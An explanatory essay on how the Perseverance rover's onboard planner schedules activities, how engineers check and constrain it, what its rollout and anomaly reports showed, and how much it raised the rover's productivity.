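### How OBP carries out a schedule

The scheduler takes time to run, so an activity it places at 10:00:00 may already be late if the scheduler finishes at 10:00:20. OBP therefore has a commit window, a short period at the start of each scheduling run in which the scheduler may not place anything new. With a window of one minute, a run that begins at 10:00 can place new activities from 10:01 onward. Any activity already due to start before then is committed, and the controller takes charge of it.

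The controller runs about once a second, according to Gaines (2025), in *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner*. It can change start times without waiting for a new schedule:

- **Pull:** if the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller starts it early.
- **Push:** if an activity isn't ready at its scheduled time, the controller delays it.
- **Veto:** if the delay becomes too long, the controller takes the activity off the schedule, and the scheduler looks for another time.

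The controller also compares actual temperatures with the predictions and heats equipment for longer if it is colder than expected. If an activity runs past its cutoff, the controller stops it and runs a cleanup sequence. Chien explains in the 2025 talk that operators can use a cutoff to protect a later activity, such as a drive that must start by a certain time.

The scheduler runs every hour. It also runs when the rover wakes or starts a new plan, and when an activity fails, ends much earlier or later than planned, or has to be stopped or vetoed.

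### An example with three activities

In this invented plan, the rover photographs a rock, drives away and photographs its new surroundings.

| Activity | Predicted length | May start between | Requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: Photograph the rock | 60 minutes | 10:00 and 11:00 | Nothing |
| B: Drive | 90 minutes | 10:00 and 13:00 | A finished, wheel motors warm |
| C: Photograph the surroundings | 30 minutes | 10:00 and 15:00 | B finished |

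The battery is at 80 per cent at 10:00 and must not fall below 40 per cent. For simplicity, every hour awake uses 10 percentage points. OBP schedules A for 10:00, B for 11:00 and C for 12:30, with the wheel motors heating from 10:30 to 11:00. The rover should be asleep by 13:00.

| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 10:40 | A finishes 20 minutes early. The scheduler runs again but leaves B at 11:00, because it predicts that the motors will still be too cold before then |
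| 10:50 | The day is warmer than predicted and the motors are ready. The controller pulls B forward and the drive begins |
| 12:30 | C is due to start, but the rover is still driving, so the controller pushes C back |
| 12:50 | B finishes after two hours, 30 minutes longer than predicted. The controller starts C |
| 13:20 | C finishes and the rover goes to sleep with 47 per cent charge |

A fixed timetable with 15 minutes of margin after each activity would have started the drive at 11:15 and stopped it at 13:00. The drive needed two hours, so it would have stopped 15 minutes before reaching its goal. OBP used the time saved on A to finish B.

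If the battery instead starts at 70 per cent, OBP accepts the original schedule because it would end at 13:00 with 40 per cent charge. But when the drive finishes at 12:50, the charge is just under 42 per cent and C needs five percentage points, so the controller can't start C without breaking the battery limit. If it can delay an activity by at most 30 minutes, it vetoes C at 13:00, when the charge is 40 per cent. The scheduler can then put the rover to sleep for an hour. If sleep adds five points an hour and waking takes no energy, C can run from 14:00 to 14:30 and end with the battery at its minimum.

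People on Earth chose the photographs, the commands for taking them, the latest start time and the battery limit, and the onboard planner chose the nap and the 14:00 start.

### What people decide and what OBP decides

| Matter | Division of authority |
| --- | --- |
| Commands within an activity | People write and approve the sequence. OBP can only run it or stop it |
| Whether and when an activity runs | OBP decides, within the windows, priorities and dependencies that people set |
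| Stopping an overrun | People set the cutoff and write the cleanup sequence. OBP applies them |
| Heating | OBP decides when to heat equipment and for how long, using tables prepared on Earth |
| Sleeping and waking | OBP decides, within the battery limits and around the communication windows |
| Communication windows | People decide. OBP cannot change them |

OBP controls heating and sleep most directly, because it acts on them without a sequence written for the day. Gaines describes heating as by far the most complicated part of the software. A heating error could leave a motor too cold to move safely or waste energy that the rover needs later.

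The rover's other software checks OBP much as it checks commands from people. A shutdown request from OBP goes through the same program as a shutdown command from Earth, and that program makes sure sleep won't interfere with a communication window. Other software settles conflicts over equipment and watches for low charge, high power use and bad temperatures. The engineers also added monitors for errors in the battery estimate and the plan. These checks can stop OBP from running two conflicting sequences at once, but not evaluate whether dropping an observation was a good choice.

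### Checking the plan with an onboard verifier

Engineers can also check the planner's output instead of proving the planner itself safe. *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Functions in Observation Satellites* (2020) proposes this for satellites that photograph the Earth. People would send a short request, such as "download this image", and onboard software would expand it into as many as eleven commands and fit them into the existing plan. Doing this well is a difficult optimisation problem, and the software would be very hard to prove safe, so the proposal treats it as untrusted. A much smaller program, the verifier, accepts or rejects each new command sequence before it runs.

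The verifier uses a state machine for each piece of equipment. For example, the satellite sends data using a modulator and an amplifier, and the command to switch on the modulator is valid only if the modulator is off and the amplifier is on. The modulator then warms up for a fixed time before its state becomes "on". Other conditions must hold for a whole period, such as the modulator staying on throughout a download. The verifier steps through the sequence, updates every state machine, and rejects the whole sequence if any condition fails.

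Suppose the amplifier takes ten seconds to switch on. A sequence that switches on the amplifier at 12:00:00 and the modulator at 12:00:08 fails because the amplifier is not yet on. If the planner moves the modulator command to 12:00:10, the amplifier will be on in time.

A verifier is sound if every sequence it accepts is safe, and complete if it accepts every safe sequence. Either property is easy to get alone, because a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither would be useful. If the verifier in the example always required a 60-second gap, it would still be sound on this point but would reject many safe plans.

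Soundness matters more than accepting every safe sequence. Rejecting a safe sequence may mean losing an image, while accepting a bad one could damage an instrument or put the satellite into safe mode, from which recovery takes hours or days. The goal of the proposal is to prove soundness and accept as many safe sequences as possible.

Such a proof would show only that accepted sequences obey the state machines, so people still have to check that the state machines describe the real satellite. In the case study, which used the specification of the AGATA research platform, three pages of requirements became a two-page model that people could review in a day. Reviewing a planner's code would take far longer. The team can replace the planner without repeating the proof, as long as the verifier stays the same.

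The case study's model left out the geometry of a photograph and the memory address of an image, among other details. It also relied on each operation taking a known time, which suits a satellite's equipment better than a rover's drive. EO-1's SCL handled uncertain timing by checking the actual state before each command. But SCL might not detect a problem until halfway through an activity, whereas the verifier can reject a sequence before its first command.

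### What encoding cannot do

A planner applies a wrong constraint as strictly as a correct one. Tran and colleagues found that errors in the spacecraft models were the most common cause of anomalies in EO-1's autonomy software.

On 15 July 2004, SCL blocked a planned transmission to Earth. Its model required the transceiver, the satellite's radio, to show the correct voltage and current before SCL could switch it on, but those readings were valid only when the radio was already on. Testing had missed the mistake because the testbed had no transceiver and its simulation always showed the "on" values. Another constraint, which was correct, prevented SCL from erasing the images after the transmission failed, and operators sent the data down manually.

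In January 2005, operators switched on the transceiver themselves for an unplanned contact. CASPER's model allowed the transceiver to go from off to on but not from on to on, so the next planned contact appeared impossible and CASPER deleted it. The operators later switched the transceiver off, but restoring the contact so close to its start was too risky. The engineers fixed both problems by removing the constraint.

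People noticed these errors because something they had planned did not happen. A missing constraint is harder to notice, since the planner produces plans that look normal until one does harm. If the model had lacked Hyperion's 19-minute limit, for example, CASPER could have planned a 25-minute observation without finding a conflict. The flight software would probably have switched off the overheating camera, but only because engineers had added that protection separately.

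OBP has a similar limitation within each activity, because it schedules using only the resources listed in the plan file. If a sequence moves both the mast and the arm but the plan file lists only the mast, OBP may schedule it alongside another activity that uses the arm. The software that resolves equipment conflicts might catch this on Mars, but finding the mistake before uplink would be better.

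Many of Perseverance's flight rules are therefore still checked on the ground. OBP enforces constraints on timing, energy and equipment use, but people and ground software must check the commands inside the sequences. Hazelrig and colleagues list reports on flight-rule dispositions and waiver requests among the team's working arrangements under OBP.

The encoded version of a rule can also fall behind the team's current practice. In an example from Hazelrig and colleagues, the team had again allowed a camera on the SuperCam instrument to operate during relay passes, but the planning software would not reflect the change for another month or two. Until then, operators had to override the old constraint by hand.

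## What did approval become when Perseverance began to plan on board?

Before October 2023, Perseverance's reviewers approved a plan that gave a start time for every block of activity. Since then, they have approved a plan file and looked at a prediction of what the onboard planner (OBP) will do with it. OBP must follow the file, but what happens on Mars may differ from the prediction.

The division of work on Earth hardly changed. Hazelrig and colleagues list about 50 agreements on what one group of planners must deliver to another. The move to onboard planning required changing one agreement and adding two, both about heating. People still write the sequences, report flight-rule dispositions and ask for waivers.

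The main change is that operators now write constraints on timing, energy and shared equipment into the plan file, and OBP applies them on Mars. Under a master sequence, ground checks confirmed that the timetable met these constraints, and the rover then followed it. For example, a reviewer used to have to confirm that the camera mast would be idle at 11:20, when the arm was due to place an instrument. Now the reviewer has to confirm that the file prevents mast use and instrument placement from overlapping at any time.

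Operators therefore have to write down preferences they could once apply by hand when planning the rover's day. Hazelrig and colleagues found that people already knew what they wanted, and that the challenge was "to get them to be upfront about it".

A ground scheduler called Copilot, which uses the same algorithms as OBP, builds the predicted schedule and produces the plan file. On 25 August 2023, six weeks before OBP took control, the team began planning with constraints so operators could practise while a master sequence still ran the rover.

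The switch to onboard planning also added work after each sol. The team has to base the next plan on what the rover did, and they can no longer read most of that from the approved timetable. An engineer has to reconstruct the plan as it ran, with help from new software.

### Simulating one day instead of many

The team simulates only the most likely day, instead of searching all possible days for bad outcomes and changing the plan to prevent them. It therefore discovers some bad outcomes, and deals with them, only after they happen on Mars.

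Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is enough because the constraints usually determine how the day will go, even if a few activities happen in a different order. The team also limits how complicated a plan can be and which activities may run in parallel. Some of these limits restrict the rover very little. For instance, heating the wheel motors is a much simpler problem if the drivers rule out driving blind at midnight.

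Four further protections cover the days that nobody has simulated: the high-fidelity simulator SSim, the way operators write their sequences, flight software that resolves conflicts over equipment, and automatic responses to faults. None depends on knowing the order of the day's activities in advance. A drive sequence contains the same commands at noon as at one o'clock, so one simulation tests most of it. The simulation is much less informative about anything that depends on the time of day or on what else is running.

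The engineers also had to be sure that the scheduler would always finish its calculations. Chien reports that they proved this by showing that the input size limits the work in each part of the algorithm. One part, which searched for a numerical solution, had no guaranteed limit, so they replaced it with a lookup in a heating table.

### What the approach leaves open

The energy check on the ground does not cover the whole plan, because the ground power model leaves out activities that operators have marked as optional. Suppose the required activities would bring the battery down to 42 per cent, the minimum is 40 per cent, and an optional film of the sky would use another five percentage points. A fixed plan could not include the film. The team can still approve a plan file that contains it, because OBP will run the film only if the battery is fuller than predicted. Hazelrig and colleagues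 describe this as lying to the model. They report that some plans under OBP would have broken the power limits under any other method.

This is safe as long as OBP estimates the battery's charge correctly. A reviewer who approves such a plan relies on a calculation that OBP will make later, using readings nobody on Earth has seen.

The heating data are another weak point. Scripts produce the tables that OBP uses to decide how long to heat each device, but *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes this automation as imperfect. People still have to review the tables by hand, and they make mistakes.

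OBP also depends on a small number of experts. By March 2025, JPL no longer had anyone assigned to develop or test OBP's flight software. Several engineers who had built or tested it still worked on the mission in other jobs and helped when problems came up, but the mission can't count on keeping them.

### Trials on Mars and rehearsals on Earth

JPL gave OBP control of the rover in stages:

| Date | Stage | What OBP controlled |
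| --- | --- | --- |
| May to July 2023 | First trial | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that moved no mechanisms |
| May to July 2023 | Second trial | More dummy activities, with real heating, sleep, waking and communication windows |
| May to July 2023 | Third trial | A whole sol of real engineering and science |
| From 5 October 2023 | First release (SP1) | Daily plans, with the activities in a set order |
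| Later, with the last features in use by May 2024 | Second release (SP2) | Daily plans with reordering, longer drives and optional activities |

The first trial was short, but it covered the basic functions. OBP started some activities early and others late, stopped some that ran too long, and handed back control when the team deactivated its plan.

The three trials confirmed that the software worked on the real rover. Because engineers had prepared all the plans well ahead of time, the trials did not show whether an ordinary shift could write and check a plan file before the uplink deadline.

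The team tested that on Earth. In November 2022, it took a plan through a nearly complete cycle, from the outline to a second day's planning, and ran it on the VSTB, the full-sized copy of the rover. The test included the first drive with OBP in control. From 2 to 14 August 2023, the team held a full rehearsal on the VSTB with normal staffing and time limits. It used the results of one rehearsed sol as the starting point for planning the next.

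The rehearsal was an unusual demand on people who were also operating a rover, and it required them to plan on their days off. They fully met 18 of its 19 objectives and partly met the other, which concerned heating that continues during the switch from one plan to the next.

### Training and the OBP Chair

More than 150 people attended a "flight school" in July 2023, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. The team also did smaller planning exercises between April and September. In one, it practised switching from OBP to a master sequence and back.

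Scientists needed some persuading. Waldram told them that they would still decide what each activity contained and when it was allowed to happen, while OBP would adjust the time within those limits. The effort was worthwhile because the rover's generator produces less power every year, so saving energy would matter more as the mission went on.

For about the first six months, the team also had a specialist called the OBP Chair, who helped write plans and assess the results. The Chair knew how OBP was likely to behave, checked its new files and reconstructed how each plan had run. People approving a plan could ask the Chair when the predicted schedule looked odd. The job was meant to be temporary, and other engineers then took over its duties.

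### What would have made the team go back

JPL also listed conditions that might make it return to the master sequence. Many concerned the length of the shift. A ten-hour first day was acceptable if the cause seemed temporary, but the team would reconsider if several one-sol plans in a row still took 8 to 8.5 hours. It had to decide by Thursday how to write Friday's three-sol plan.

The team had a formula for the burden of temporary workarounds. It multiplied each workaround's complexity by how long it would last, then added up the results for each role and for the whole shift. Hazelrig and colleagues call the result "role pain" and give no limit for it.

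The two technical criteria were a simulator problem that left a gap in command validation, and heating. The team expected to go back if the heating "even so much as looks at us weirdly".

Later anomaly reports included three or four cases of flawed heating data, but the team stayed with OBP. The team may have meant the heating criterion to apply only in the first weeks, or it may have decided that it understood these cases well enough. The criterion had no numerical threshold or end date, which left much to the judgment of the people applying it, who by then had good reasons to keep the new system.

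### From a fixed order to a flexible one

In the first release, activities could start early or late and run longer or shorter, but their order did not change. Reviewers could still read the predicted schedule much as they had read a timetable, as long as they did not rely on the exact times.

This gave operators time to get used to writing constraints and tool developers time to confirm that the ground software encoded them correctly. Waldram reports that the team came to trust OBP once they saw the savings in time and energy. The restrictions then became the main obstacle to further savings, and lifting them became the highest priority after urgent fixes.

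The second release let OBP change the order of activities within the constraints. It also made better use of the battery on drives. When planning a drive, the team has to limit its length so that the predicted charge stays above 40 per cent. The battery is usually fuller than predicted, so the team can now allow a longer drive, and the drive's own sequence can stop the rover if the charge falls too low.

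Atmospheric scientists have made particular use of optional activities. On one sol, OBP started filming dust devils two hours earlier than planned, and a scientist was pleased because the new time was better for seeing them. The reviewers had approved only a window that included this start time, which was enough because filming the sky is harmless at any hour in the window.

### Capabilities that stayed off

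OBP's flight software contains several features that the mission has never used and does not intend to. They include activities that expand to fill spare time, preferred start times, automatic management of data volume, and some complicated kinds of dependency. According to Waldram, the reasons differed, but in each case the feature was not useful enough to justify the testing, rehearsals and work on ground tools.

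Without preferred start times, operators who want an activity to start later than OBP would choose have to narrow its window in the daily plan, which also leaves OBP less room to adapt.

Some hardware did not suit flexible scheduling. The heater switch on the small arm that handles rock samples puts extra load on that arm. To keep the arm's force measurements accurate and avoid damage, operators have to keep the rover awake through several activities when OBP might otherwise put it to sleep.

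The SHERLOC instrument has a narrow permitted temperature range, and Waldram reports that it tolerates flexible heating badly. But Chien uses SHERLOC as his example of how OBP improves science by keeping an instrument closer to its ideal temperature. Both could be right, since a narrow range increases both the benefit of accurate heating and the harm from a mistake.

### The 25 anomaly reports

The mission filed 159 anomaly reports between October 2023 and March 2025. Waldram connects 25 of them with the new system, a generous count that includes anything that was new in operations.

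Six of the 25 concerned activities that failed. He divides the blame for them as follows, with half a report for a shared cause:

| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Flaws in the heating data supplied to OBP | 3.5 |
| OBP's own flight software | 1.5 |
| A ground tool or process | 1 |

In one of the software cases, an activity was not scheduled, and OBP was only part of the reason. In the other, the team activated a plan through a relay orbiter, which was unusual, and this exposed a flaw that made the rover reject the plan file. The other reports covered activities that ran at an unexpected time, differences between power models, and errors in the ground software's list of what could run in parallel. Some just recorded people learning the system.

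People give OBP both the heating data and the list of parallel activities, so the pattern resembles EO-1's, where faulty models caused more trouble than the planner's code. Reviewers' time is therefore probably better spent on changes to these inputs than on the predicted schedule.

Waldram says that far more of the 25 problems were found on the ground, some of them in SSim, than on the rover. He gives no exact split, but this is decent evidence that checking plan files before transmission still works. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that nobody noticed, because a wrong constraint that merely makes OBP choose a worse time may leave nothing to report.

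### How much more does the rover get done?

JPL has published running totals for the time under OBP, most recently in the abstract of a talk by Chien for a conference in October 2026:

| Up to | Plans | Sols | Activities | Distance driven | Rock cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
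| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km | More than 10 |

About 702 sols passed between 5 October 2023 and 25 September 2025, so OBP's plans covered roughly 93 per cent of them. One of the cores, Sapphire Canyon, may preserve signs of ancient life. The rover drilled it on sol 1215, during a three-sol plan. These figures show that the mission came to rely on OBP for its most valuable work, but not how much the rover would have done without it.

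Average planning time fell to 6.5 hours by January 2025. By March, one-sol plans averaged less than six hours, about an hour less than when OBP took over. Some of that improvement may have come from practice and better tools, and planning still took longer than the five hours the mission had wanted at landing. One of the original goals was to start using the planner 90 days after landing, but it took about 31 months.

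The best-documented gain comes from optional activities. In an informal analysis, Chien estimated their contribution at about 7.7 per cent and found that 96 per cent of them ran successfully.

Such a high success rate slightly weakens the case for OBP. If nearly every optional activity fits, the ground model must have underestimated the available energy, and a better model might have let the team put many of these activities in a fixed plan. OBP's advantage is that the team can include them all without risking the required activities on days when the optional ones don't fit. Scientists may also now mark some activities as optional that they would once have requested in the normal way, so the 7.7 per cent may not all be extra work.

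In October 2026, the magazine Aerospace America reported on a paper that gave a larger figure for the gain in science productivity, more than 10 per cent. The next day, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reported that the rover's idle time had fallen significantly.

The meaning of a 10 per cent gain depends on the baseline. A comparison with the rover's work before October 2023 would credit OBP with the effects of other changes. Maimone and colleagues report that between September 2024 and December 2025, a flight software update improved autonomous navigation, and the rover drove with higher limits on tilt and slip. The terrain and the science goals changed too. A comparison with a calculated timetable for the same sols would avoid most of this problem, but the result would depend on how much margin planners were assumed to have added.

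The team has recorded how long each activity took, and could work out which ones a fixed plan would have cut off or left out. A calculation like this is probably the best anyone can do, because there was no second rover in Jezero Crater running on a master sequence to compare with. It would be better if people outside the project did it, since nearly all the published evidence comes from engineers who built OBP or operate it. Those engineers report its faults quite freely, which makes their account more believable.

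OBP's safety record is good, but it is weak evidence on its own. Hazelrig and colleagues rated OBP as riskier than the master sequence when it entered service, and by March 2025 they rated the two as equally risky. But 700 sols without losing the rover would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a risk of loss greater than about 1 in 230 per sol, and nobody would accept a risk anywhere near that. The case for OBP's safety rests mainly on its testing and on the other software that limits what it can do.

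The mission also had advantages a new one would lack. The test campaign began after about 500 sols of conventional operations, and OBP took over after more than 900, so the engineers knew how the hardware behaved and could turn old plans into tests. A lander that needed an onboard planner from its first day would have to get that experience some other way.

### When the rover still follows a fixed sequence

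By September 2025, no anomaly had made the team stop using OBP for normal planning. But the team still uses a master sequence while the rover is in safe mode, during flight software updates, and when Mars passes behind the Sun. After a serious fault, engineers presumably want to know exactly what the rover will do next. They would also have reason not to depend on OBP while updating the flight software, since OBP is part of it. And when Mars is behind the Sun, the rover must operate for weeks without new commands, so a simple, predictable plan is probably more useful than an efficient one.

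The team therefore has to stay competent in both methods. Waldram had hoped to avoid this as far as possible, because it increases the risk of command errors and makes training harder. Under the practice Hazelrig and colleagues describe, recovery from the safe mode of October 2026 would have required a master sequence, which most planners had stopped writing daily three years earlier.
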